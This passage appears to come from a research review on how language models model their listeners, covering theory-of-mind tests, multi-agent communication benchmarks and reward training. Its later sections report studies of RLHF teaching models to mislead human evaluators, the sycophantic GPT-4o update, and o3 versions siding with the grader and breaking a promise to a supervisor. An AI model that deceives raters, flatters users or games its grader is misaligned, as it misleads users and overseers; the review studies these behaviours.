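Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found something similar in predictions of behavior. Llama-3.1-8B identified characters' mental states correctly 99.4% of the time but predicted what they would do correctly only 28.9% of the time. With two possible answers, that is well below chance, so the errors were systematic rather than random. Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised its accuracy to 63.2%. Saxena and colleagues point out that such a recovery shows the model can do better, but not that it already had all the knowledge it needed.

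Newer models can have the same problem when speaking freely. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, had models play characters who overheard remarks they could not understand, such as one in Spanish about a mirror in a warehouse. Ten of 11 open models usually recognized that the character could not understand the remark, but often revealed its content when asked about it in character. GPT-6 Sol and four of the five other commercial models rarely did. Some of the open models' success depended on how the scene information was laid out. Gemma-4-31B never revealed speech its character could not hear under one layout, but did so in most scenes under another layout of the same kind of information. This experiment tests whether a model can keep to its own character's knowledge, which is a different skill from predicting what a listener knows.

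Models that reason in writing may do some of their listener modeling in the text. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test* (2026) reports that they typically write out what each player knows before they act, and that models did much better when the prompt already listed this information. When Qwen reasons before giving a Wavelength clue, it often considers several options. A search for a listener model inside the network could miss a comparison made in the written reasoning.

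### Whether human pragmatics applies to machines

Some philosophers object to asking whether a language model contains a listener model. Grice's theory describes people who have beliefs and purposes and want others to recognize their intentions. If a language model only predicts text, it may have no beliefs or purposes. Gvoždiak (2025) argues in *Pragmatics beyond humans* that Gricean theories rest on assumptions about humans that fit language models poorly. He considers RSA more suitable because it treats communication as optimization.

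The bounded pragmatic speaker makes even fewer assumptions than RSA because its listener model doesn't have to start from literal truth. The intention z can be whatever the language model is prompted to convey, and the listener model can be any procedure that predicts an interpretation, so neither requires consciousness or a wish to be understood.

This reply defends the formula as a description, but it doesn't support any claim about what happens inside a network. The objection also matters in practice, because researchers often look for human categories inside networks. Tsvilodub and colleagues chose their stories because similar ones had worked in brain studies, but a network may not divide its work as a brain does. If the stories about irony and deceit fail to pick out the right units, the network may have no listener model, or it may have one organized in a way the stories don't reveal.

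Gvoždiak also argues that treating machines as substitutes for human speakers draws attention away from how people change their behavior when they talk to machines. This matters for a listener model learned from human writing, which would mostly reflect how people interpret one another. The experiment with messages attributed to ChatGPT suggests that people may interpret the same words differently when they know a machine wrote them.

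## Experiments in which machines speak to machines

When the listener is also a program, researchers can choose how it reasons and then measure how much worse a speaker does when it misjudges the listener. Naszádi, Oliehoek and Monz (2024) did this in *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels*, using simulated speakers and listeners that differed in how deeply they reasoned about each other.

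### Speakers that misjudge their listeners

In the game, the listener sees several pictures of colored shapes and must pick the one the speaker means. A message can name the color, the shape or both. The speakers follow the RSA formulas, with a small penalty for each word, and are given exact information about which words fit which pictures. The "plain" speaker chooses messages suited to a literal listener, and the "concise" speaker chooses messages suited to a pragmatic one. With five pictures, the plain speaker named both color and shape in 24% of its messages and the concise speaker in 9%.

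The listeners are neural networks that learned the words from examples and sometimes get them wrong. The same trained network serves as a literal listener on its own and as a pragmatic listener when pragmatic reasoning is added.

| | Literal listener | Pragmatic listener |
|---|---|---|
| Plain speaker | 85.5% | 85.6% |
| Concise speaker | 80.5% | 81.2% |

The concise speaker does worst with a literal listener, whose reasoning it overestimates. But pairing it with the pragmatic listener it assumes recovers only 0.7 points and leaves it 4.4 points below the plain speaker. It loses more accuracy by assuming that the listener knows every word. The plain speaker makes the same assumption, but its extra words help when the listener misunderstands one of them. Underestimating the listener's reasoning did not reduce accuracy, so a speaker that is unsure of its listener model should probably say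 more.

The same was true during learning. Both kinds of listener ended up 1.6 points more accurate when they learned from the plain speaker. Pragmatic learners also beat literal learners by about four points, whichever speaker taught them.

Mismatched reasoning does much more harm when the players cannot talk. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, had pairs of language-model agents choose between two options for 15 rounds, scoring five points whenever their choices differed. A depth-0 agent did not model its partner, a depth-1 agent expected a depth-0 partner, and a depth-2 agent expected a depth-1 partner. When agents remembered only the previous round, pairs one level apart scored the maximum of 75 and all other pairs scored zero. Two depth-1 agents, for example, each expected the other to switch, so neither switched.

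An agent that estimated its partner's depth from past choices scored at least 70 with every fixed partner. Two copies of one version of this agent scored zero when paired with each other, but two copies of a more exploratory version averaged 68.

The right choice in this game depends entirely on predicting the partner. In the shape game, by contrast, a speaker with a wrong listener model still conveys some information, because "red" rules out the blue shapes however deeply the listener reasons. Mismatch also mattered less in Mu and colleagues' game when they added a third option and made the agents' choices more random. In that version, mismatched pairs averaged between 40 and 66 points.

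### Three directors and one builder

*CRAFT* tests language models as speakers in a task where no speaker sees the whole structure being described. Three "directors" tell a "builder" how to make a structure of colored blocks on a three-by-three board, with stacks up to three blocks high. Small blocks fill one cell and large blocks fill two. Each director sees one wall of the finished structure, and the builder sees only the board and the directors' messages. The walls cover seven of the nine stacks, so nobody can describe the inner two.

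On each turn, one to three directors write private reasoning and then a public message, and the builder places or removes one block. The researchers tested 15 models as directors, always with GPT-4o-mini as the builder, on 20 structures with 20 turns each.

GPT-4o-mini also graded the directors. It judged whether their private reasoning identified a missing block, whether each message took account of the information others had, and whether the messages together were enough to find a correct move. Progress is the average of three measures of how closely the board matches the target.

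| | Seven proprietary models | Eight open models |
|---|---|---|
| Private reasoning | 0.829 | 0.658 |
| Listener-aware messages | 0.642 | 0.502 |
| Messages sufficient together | 0.452 | 0.499 |
| Progress | 0.387 | 0.525 |

The proprietary models scored higher as individual speakers but made less progress. But the groups overlap a great deal. Gemini-3-Flash made the most progress (0.675), followed by the small open model Mistral-7B (0.631), while Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.285. If each model counts as one observation, a difference in progress this large between the groups would arise by chance about 9% of the time.

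### Too many removals

The weaker teams spent many of their turns removing blocks. A checking program that knew the target recommended a placement 95% of the time. Yet the builder tried to remove a block on 40% of its turns with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as director and on 54% with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 12% for Mistral-7B. An unnecessary removal wastes a turn, and if the block was correct, putting it back takes another.

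In one game, two directors played by the open model Qwen-32B asked the builder to remove an orange block from the bottom layer. The block was in the middle layer, so the move failed and the board stayed the same. The directors repeated the mistake on the following turns, and the builder kept obeying them although the checking program recommended placing a block elsewhere. *CRAFT* calls this a correction spiral.

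The researchers looked for the cause with a mediation analysis, which tests whether one factor is related to another through a third. They scored how much a director's messages focused on what only that director could see. This score accounted for 33% of the variation in progress among the 15 models. The "remove gap", the share of turns spent on removals minus the share on which the checking program recommended one, accounted for 61%. Together they accounted for 63%, so the score added almost nothing to the remove gap. *CRAFT* concludes that directors who make better use of their own view ask for more corrections, which use up the turns.

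This is weak evidence of a causal chain. After controlling for the remove gap, the correlation between the unique-view score and progress was −0.25, but with 15 models the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.69 to 0.33. Removals also slow progress almost by definition, because a turn spent removing a block cannot be spent placing one. The link between the two does not explain why the directors asked for removals.

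*CRAFT* describes the spiral as specific to proprietary models, although its main example comes from an open model. Among the open models, a higher unique-view score was associated with slightly more progress. The explanation therefore depends on the seven proprietary models, but the p-values reported for that group match a calculation based on only five models.

### A formula for several speakers

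*CRAFT* extends the bounded pragmatic speaker to three directors by multiplying their base speakers by one joint listener model:

π*(u₁, u₂, u₃ | z*, c) ∝ S_base,1(u₁) × S_base,2(u₂) × S_base,3(u₃) × L_joint(z* | u₁, u₂, u₃, c)

L_joint(z* | u₁, u₂, u₃, c) ∝ exp[ λ₁R₁(u₁) + λ₂R₂(u₂) + λ₃R₃(u₃) ]

Here π* is the best joint policy, Rᵢ is the progress due to director i's message, and λᵢ is the weight on that director. The rewards also depend on the board and the target, which are fixed within a turn.

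The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so this policy splits into three separate factors, each of the form S_base,i(uᵢ) × exp[λᵢRᵢ(uᵢ)]. The appendix to *CRAFT* takes this same step to confirm that the extension keeps the original form. Because the factors are separate, no director's best message depends on what the other two say. The formula therefore doesn't require each director to supply what the others have not, although *CRAFT* claims that the policy does.

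Suppose two directors can each mention block A or block B, which are equally likely to occur to them, and the builder needs to hear about both. If each mention earns a reward of 1, every combination earns 2, and the directors name the same block half the time. If the reward were instead the number of different blocks mentioned, naming the same block would earn 1 and naming different blocks would earn 2, so the directors would name the same block only 27% of the time. This second reward can't be written as a sum with one term per director.

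Directors could still avoid repetition if their base speakers accounted for the other messages. *CRAFT* includes those messages in each director's context, but its proof assumes that the base speakers are independent given the shared history. Without that assumption, multiplying the three probabilities would not generally give a valid joint distribution.

The proof also multiplies the base speakers by the joint listener and presents the result as optimal without stating what the joint policy maximizes. Using the RLHF objective with the sum of the three rewards would fill this gap. The formula would then be correct, but the task would be one in which the directors have no reason to coordinate.

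*CRAFT* also claims that a group can fail even when every director avoids the single-speaker causes of failure. The printed formula rules this out, because directors who each follow their own factor jointly follow the best policy, so the claim has to rest on the experiment. When the builder didn't make a recommended move, the messages scored much lower as a group than when it did, but the scores for reasoning and for individual messages were nearly the same. However, when GPT-4o-mini graded the group, it also saw the recommended moves and the builder's account of its own move. One grading question was whether the builder had understood, so some of the difference may reflect the grader's knowledge of the outcome. Group failures are still plausible, since three directors can each sensibly ask for a different move.

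### What the list of correct moves changes

On every turn, the builder received up to five moves that the checking program had verified against the target, to keep the builder's own spatial reasoning from affecting the results. A builder that ignored the directors and picked from this list at random would have done better than any team in the study. Starting from an empty board, each listed move fills at least one cell correctly, and a correct move is always available. Twenty turns would therefore complete at least 20 of the 21 to 25 cells, which is at least 80%, while the best team averaged 72%.

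The builder could make moves that were not on the list, and often did when the directors asked for them. How often it kept to the list had a correlation of 0.96 with progress. The progress score therefore partly measures how little the directors distracted the builder, so a model could score well without saying anything useful. Gemini-3-Flash made the most progress but had the lowest score of the 15 models for listener-aware messages, 0.237. One published error is a turn in which one Gemini director sent no message and another's message was cut off. *CRAFT* does not report a test with silent directors, which would show how much the messages contributed.

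The instructions also favored agreement over new information. The researchers told the builder to act first on anything that two or more directors agreed on, and told the directors to reason only from their own view. However, messages that added something new scored higher on the grading questions. Across the 15 models, the score for new information correlated negatively with progress (−0.62). The builder's instructions may explain this correlation, which need not mean that skilled communication is harmful.

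The grades are uncertain. No human checked them, and when the researchers compared GPT-4o-mini's grades with GPT-4o's, the two gave the same answer to 60% of the questions about reasoning, 68% of those about individual messages and 83% of those about the group. The two graders agreed more on how the graded models ranked.

The proprietary directors could also write 2,000 or 3,000 tokens (words or word fragments) per turn, while the open ones were limited to 512. The higher limit may explain part of the proprietary directors' lead in private reasoning, but if anything it should have helped their progress. Newer models have superseded all 15 directors. A stronger builder than GPT-4o-mini might also have refused requests that had just failed.

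### Later tests with private information

In July 2026, some of the same researchers returned to the game in *Flout at Your Own Risk* (VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2026). They first measured how well models did when nothing was hidden. The games now began from boards at various stages of completion. A single GPT-4.1-mini builder that saw all three walls raised the completed share of the structure by 62 percentage points, to 92% on average. When directors had to instruct the builder, the gain was only 10 points with all the walls visible to everyone, and 6 points with private views.

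The drop from 62 to 10 suggests that talking causes more trouble than hidden information does. But the single builder also received a list of three correct moves each turn, which the teams did not. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the difficulty of communicating from the loss of that list, which could nearly solve the task by itself.

Instead of the list, the teams' builder had a tool to try out each director's instruction and see its estimated effect on progress. This resembles best-of-N sampling in which the directors propose the candidates and the judge has information about the target. Without the tool, the gain with private views fell from 5.8 points to 1.4.

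When GPT-4.1-mini played the directors, a prompt to consider how well each message followed Grice's maxims raised the gain from 5.8 to 8.7, a result at the edge of statistical significance. The prompt made almost no difference when the newer GPT-5.4-mini played the directors. VanderHoeven and colleagues suggest that the newer model already words its instructions for a literal listener, as the RSA speaker does. The prompt's effect may also be too small to measure in 40 games.

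They also found a possible reason for the needless corrections. Directors had to keep speaking after their own wall was complete, when they had little left to suggest except changes to correct work. They still gave instructions about that wall, and the builder's moves failed more often when it followed those instructions.

People playing the original game rely heavily on questions. In one recorded exchange, the builder and directors made 23 remarks in about 30 seconds before removing one small block. But the builder in *CRAFT* asked at most one question per director model in roughly 400 turns. *ECHO* (2026) describes how to train the builder to seek information, with a small reward for clarifying questions.

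Better record-keeping can also prevent repeated mistakes. In *MASBench*, Chu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave five agents private calendars and had them agree on a 20-minute meeting. A program checked whether everyone was free, so the scores did not depend on a language model's judgment. With DeepSeek-v3.2, the agents succeeded 22.5% of the time in unstructured conversation. A record of proposed and rejected times raised this to 38%, and adding fixed stages for searching, proposing and voting raised it to 63%. Three other models also did best with both aids. Much of the failure in unstructured conversation therefore came from how the agents organized it, and a better listener model alone might not fix that.

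*The Collaboration Gap* (2025) reports that, in maze tests of 32 models, models that did well alone did worse when working with an identical copy of themselves. A model that uses its own reactions to predict its listener's should be most accurate with such a partner. The drop suggests that a similar listener is not enough for success, although the copies also had to combine information and agree on each step. When models of different strengths worked together, the result depended heavily on which one spoke first.

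Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) prove in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* that partners in this position can get stuck on the wrong answer if they exchange only their preferred actions. Suppose Alice's first clue makes "yes" 70% likely, and Bob's clue lowers this to 55%. Alice has a second clue that would lower it to 45%, but she can interpret it only if she knows Bob's. If they exchange only their preferred answers, both say "yes", and Alice never learns that Bob's clue made "yes" less likely. If they exchange probabilities, Bob's 55% reveals his clue, so Alice can interpret her second one and change the answer to "no".

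Stating probabilities helps the listener only if they are reliable. When language models stated probabilities in the maze task, their messages were often no more useful than simply naming an action. The researchers then used earlier outcomes to correct the probabilities, so that options rated at 70% would be right about 70% of the time. Every model they tested made better decisions with the corrected probabilities.

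## What reward training teaches a model about its listener

In RLHF, the listener model is whatever the reward model learned from people's ratings. Nguyen considers a reward model a poor listener because it covers only one intention, predicts only an immediate judgment, and returns only a number.

### One row of a table

Nguyen pictures the real listener as a table with a row for every intention and a column for every utterance. Each column gives the probability that the listener would infer each intention from that utterance. A reward model covers only the row for the speaker's actual intention. If the speaker wants to write a short, faithful summary and has two drafts, that row gives the probability that the listener would infer this intention from each draft.

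| The reader infers that the writer aimed for | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|
| a short and faithful summary | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| a short summary, accurate or not | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| a faithful summary of any length | 0.05 | 0.35 |

A reward model with only the information in the top row would give both drafts the same score, say 6 out of 10. Draft A needs its facts checked and draft B needs cutting, but the score doesn't indicate which draft needs which change. Nguyen uses the same score to make the point that a model learns little about what to change in its summary by predicting the grade a reader would give it.

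Scoring the same draft against different prompts would not fill in the other rows, even though reward models usually take the prompt as input. The training data normally compare two replies to one prompt, and adding five points to the score of every reply to that prompt would leave all the predicted comparisons unchanged. Scores for different prompts therefore have no common scale, so a developer cannot convert them into probabilities of different intentions.

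Nguyen's criticism is that the reward in RLHF doesn't teach models to imagine other interpretations. Nguyen doesn't claim that the models are unable to do this, and they may have learned it from written records of human thought.

### Being understood and being approved of

Raters usually say which reply they prefer, and people can prefer a reply that leaves them with a false belief. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a report full of errors, and the assistant intends to convey that the report needs major changes. A blunt reply gets this across to 90% of users, and 50% approve of it. A soft reply gets it across to 40%, but 80% approve. The base speaker is equally likely to produce either reply.

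| What the listener model predicts | Says the blunt reply | Says the soft reply | Users who understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 69% | 31% | 75% |
| Approval | 38% | 62% | 59% |
| Understanding, raised to the fourth power | 96% | 4% | 88% |
| Approval, raised to the fourth power | 13% | 87% | 47% |

Raising the predictions to the fourth power has the same effect as cutting the RLHF penalty β to a quarter. This helps users if the listener model predicts understanding, but harms them if it predicts approval. The reward model in this example predicts approval without error, so more accurate ratings would not solve the problem.

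### Persuasion without accuracy

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for this effect in two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs. The researchers gave 45 people three minutes per answer or ten minutes per program to judge whether it was correct.

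| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chat preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. For programs, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. The model was in effect learning to satisfy a hurried programmer who tries a couple of easy cases. After training, some incorrect programs passed every test the evaluators wrote, and the incorrect programs were harder to read.

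The results for questions are much less secure. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models never saw the stories. As listeners, they could therefore judge only whether an argument sounded convincing. The model in training saw only a small part of each story, which lacked the necessary information in 86% to 88% of cases, so it could rarely have learned to answer correctly.

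A rerun of the training with general chat preferences used whole stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the stories shortened again and the other changes kept, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Missing text therefore explains why the model failed to learn the right answers, but does not fully explain why it got worse in the original set-up.

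Chandna and colleagues found that the programming setup cut off about a third of the prompts and limited the length of the answers, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They did not repeat the tests with people or retrain the programming model. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but think these experiments exaggerate its effect.

### An update that users liked

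The problem appeared in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

In the product form, adding a second reward multiplies in a second listener model:

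exp[ (R₁ + R₂) / β ] = exp(R₁/β) × exp(R₂/β)

The new listener was a user who had just read a reply. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI then relied on much the same listener to judge the result. A small group of users tried the update and liked it, so the company released it, although some expert testers had felt its behavior was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release, and users' immediate approval is a poor way to detect it because sycophantic answers tend to win that approval.

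In its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI blamed a focus on short-term feedback that neglected how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. This is close to Nguyen's objection that a reward model predicts only an immediate judgment. But the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI published no figures for the effect of each change, so the ratings' share of the blame is unknown.

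### Sycophancy before reward training

Much of a model's sycophancy can come from training that precedes the preference stage. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The models first learned to predict text, then imitated example responses, and then learned from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. After the imitation stage, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after the preference stage. The preference stage raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

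Imitation had much larger effects on some tests, raising scores by 27 to 35 points on a test of how far models protect a user's self-image. The largest rise after the imitation stage was in OLMo 3's rate of agreeing with users' opinions, which went from 81.8% to 93.5% after reinforcement learning with automatic checks. That training involves no human approval.

These results don't rule out OpenAI's explanation. The three models learned directly from preference pairs, without a separate reward model, and none of them had a reward based on users' thumbs-up ratings. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) also shows that the effect of preference training depends on the starting model and the reward. Sycophancy increases if sycophantic replies are overrepresented among the starting model's high-reward replies. If the starting model agrees with a false claim 20% of the time, and exp(R/β) averages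 2 for those replies and 1 for the others, it will agree a third of the time after training. If the two averages were equal, the rate would stay at 20%.

Researchers also disagree about the origin of sycophancy because they measure different behaviors. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. Every base model already shifted towards an answer that someone in the prompt had suggested, and shifted more when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable source.

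When the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," base models mostly kept their answers, while every version with further training dropped theirs more often. If the user named a different answer, most of these further-trained versions gave up firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones. A speaker that treated the objection as evidence would give up loosely held answers more often, so this looks more like compliance.

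Some of the versions that gave way had been trained only to imitate example responses. The base speaker can therefore already have a habit of pleasing the user when reward training begins. Developers who compare the finished model only with the original text predictor may blame the reward model for a habit that came from the examples.

### Siding with the grader

The listener that a model learns to satisfy may be the grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, rather than a person. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) examined whether OpenAI's o3 followed the preferences of its users and developers or those of the grader. The study used versions of o3 from four points in a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

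These motives produce the same behavior whenever everyone wants the same thing. The researchers therefore made two copies of each version and trained them on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one coding style and users preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the preferences. If each copy tends towards the style that its documents attribute to the grader, the model follows the grader's preferences over the users'. For other pairs of copies, the documents set the grader's preferences against those of OpenAI's leadership or against European law.

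Averaged over 14 coding tests, late versions of the model sided with the grader more than early versions did, whoever the opponent was. Their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less. The increase varied in size, and was clear on two of the four main tests but uncertain on the other two.

A second experiment put honesty in conflict with finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but then needed the tool to complete its work. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

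| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Documents say the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In one published example, the late version recalled that leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure, considered whether the grader would pass its work, and then broke the commitment.

This is stronger evidence of a listener model than a match between a model's outputs and a formula, because the researchers changed what the model had learned about the grader and its choices changed in the predicted direction. But the model was predicting how its output would be scored, not how a reader would interpret its words. The versions tested also had no safety training, so the figures do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

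### Ratings after the consequences

Developers can change the listener by changing when people give their ratings. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise customers choosing among three products. If customers rate the chatbot right after the conversation, it can earn a higher rating by raising false hopes, for example by claiming that a television has 8K resolution when it doesn't.

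In their method, another language model simulates the purchase and reveals whether the product meets the customer's needs before the rating is given. Because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on the chatbot's claims, the chatbot gains nothing from making the customer too optimistic, even if the simulation has other errors.

A language model also supplied the training ratings, but 200 people took part in the final tests. Ratings run from 1 to 5. The benefit is −1 for a product without the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

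| Training feedback | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | Benefit | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally before learning the outcome. A trial based on first impressions, like OpenAI's, would not have shown the difference between them. The first had learned to satisfy a customer who still expected a good purchase, while the second had learned to satisfy one who knew what they had bought.

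The task suits this method unusually well because each customer has one clear requirement that the simulation can check. There is no comparable way to check advice about a career or a marriage, and its effects may take years to appear.

Other researchers extend the reward to whole conversations. *CollabLLM* (2025) simulates several ways a conversation might continue after a reply and scores the reply by how well those conversations achieve the user's goal. *MUSIC* (2025) changes reward models' training data, which mostly pairs conversations that differ only in their final replies. Reward models trained on pairs that differed throughout agreed better with advanced language-model judges on long exchanges and did no worse on single replies.

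Users also differ in what they need from a conversation. *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (2025) simulated a child and an expert. Its method achieved the best score over the whole conversation for both, while each rival method did best for only one of them. But a simulated user is a listener model, so rewards from simulated conversations may teach a model to communicate better with the simulator than with people. In Wavelength, for example, Qwen's clues worked better for Qwen than for people.

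### A speaker who considers what the listener will do

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, give a formula for a speaker who cares about the results of the listener's actions. The speaker advises someone who will visit H patches of mushrooms and pick one mushroom at each. The speaker can see only the first patch. The value of an utterance is

U(u) = (1/H) × U_present(u) + (1 − 1/H) × U_future(u)

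U_present is the reward the listener can expect at the first patch, and U_future is the average expected reward at later patches. The speaker can give an instruction, such as "Pick the spotted red mushroom," or a description, such as "Spots add one point to a mushroom's value."

Suppose an instruction earns 2 points at the first patch and an average of zero afterwards, while a description earns 1.5 points at the first patch and 1 at each later one. If the listener visits only one patch, the instruction is better. Over four patches, the description is better, averaging 1.125 points per patch against the instruction's 0.5. The 99 people in the experiment likewise preferred instructions for one patch and descriptions for two or four. A speaker rewarded only for the first patch would have too little reason to explain anything.

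A speaker who wants the listener to do well may still have a reason to lie. Suppose the listener chooses between a spotted mushroom worth 1 point and a plain one worth 0, picking each with probability proportional to the exponential of its expected value. The listener picks the spotted mushroom 73% of the time if the speaker truthfully says that spots are worth 1, and 88% of the time if the speaker says they are worth 2.

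The participants often chose the true description anyway. Sumers and colleagues suggest combining their model with one in which the speaker also wants the listener to have accurate beliefs. Rewards based on consequences likewise discourage language models from telling falsehoods that harm the user, but not falsehoods that help. This hardly mattered in the shopping experiment, because a false claim about a required feature usually led to a bad purchase.

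### Feedback that carries more than a score

A choice between two replies conveys at most one bit of information, and a score from 1 to 10 at most 3.3 bits. A written comment can identify the sentence that needs changing. Nguyen suggests telling the speaker which intention the listener inferred, which would provide information from the other rows of the table. He cites a 2021 algorithm he developed with colleagues that learned from descriptions in words and needed fewer examples than reinforcement learning. Written comments from people are expensive, so Nguyen proposes that language models write many of them. The speaker's training would then depend on how well those models predict people's reactions.

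Chatbot users already provide some of this feedback when they reply. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) uses the user's next message to assign credit for the agent's preceding steps, since the user may approve an action, reject a proposal or correct a misunderstanding. Unlike a thumbs-down, a correction can reveal what the user thought the agent meant.

A reward model could also reason in writing about several ways a reader might take a reply before it gives a score. If it passes on only the score, the speaker learns nothing from the reasoning itself. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* trained models against judges of this kind and found that the judges can still have exploitable flaws.
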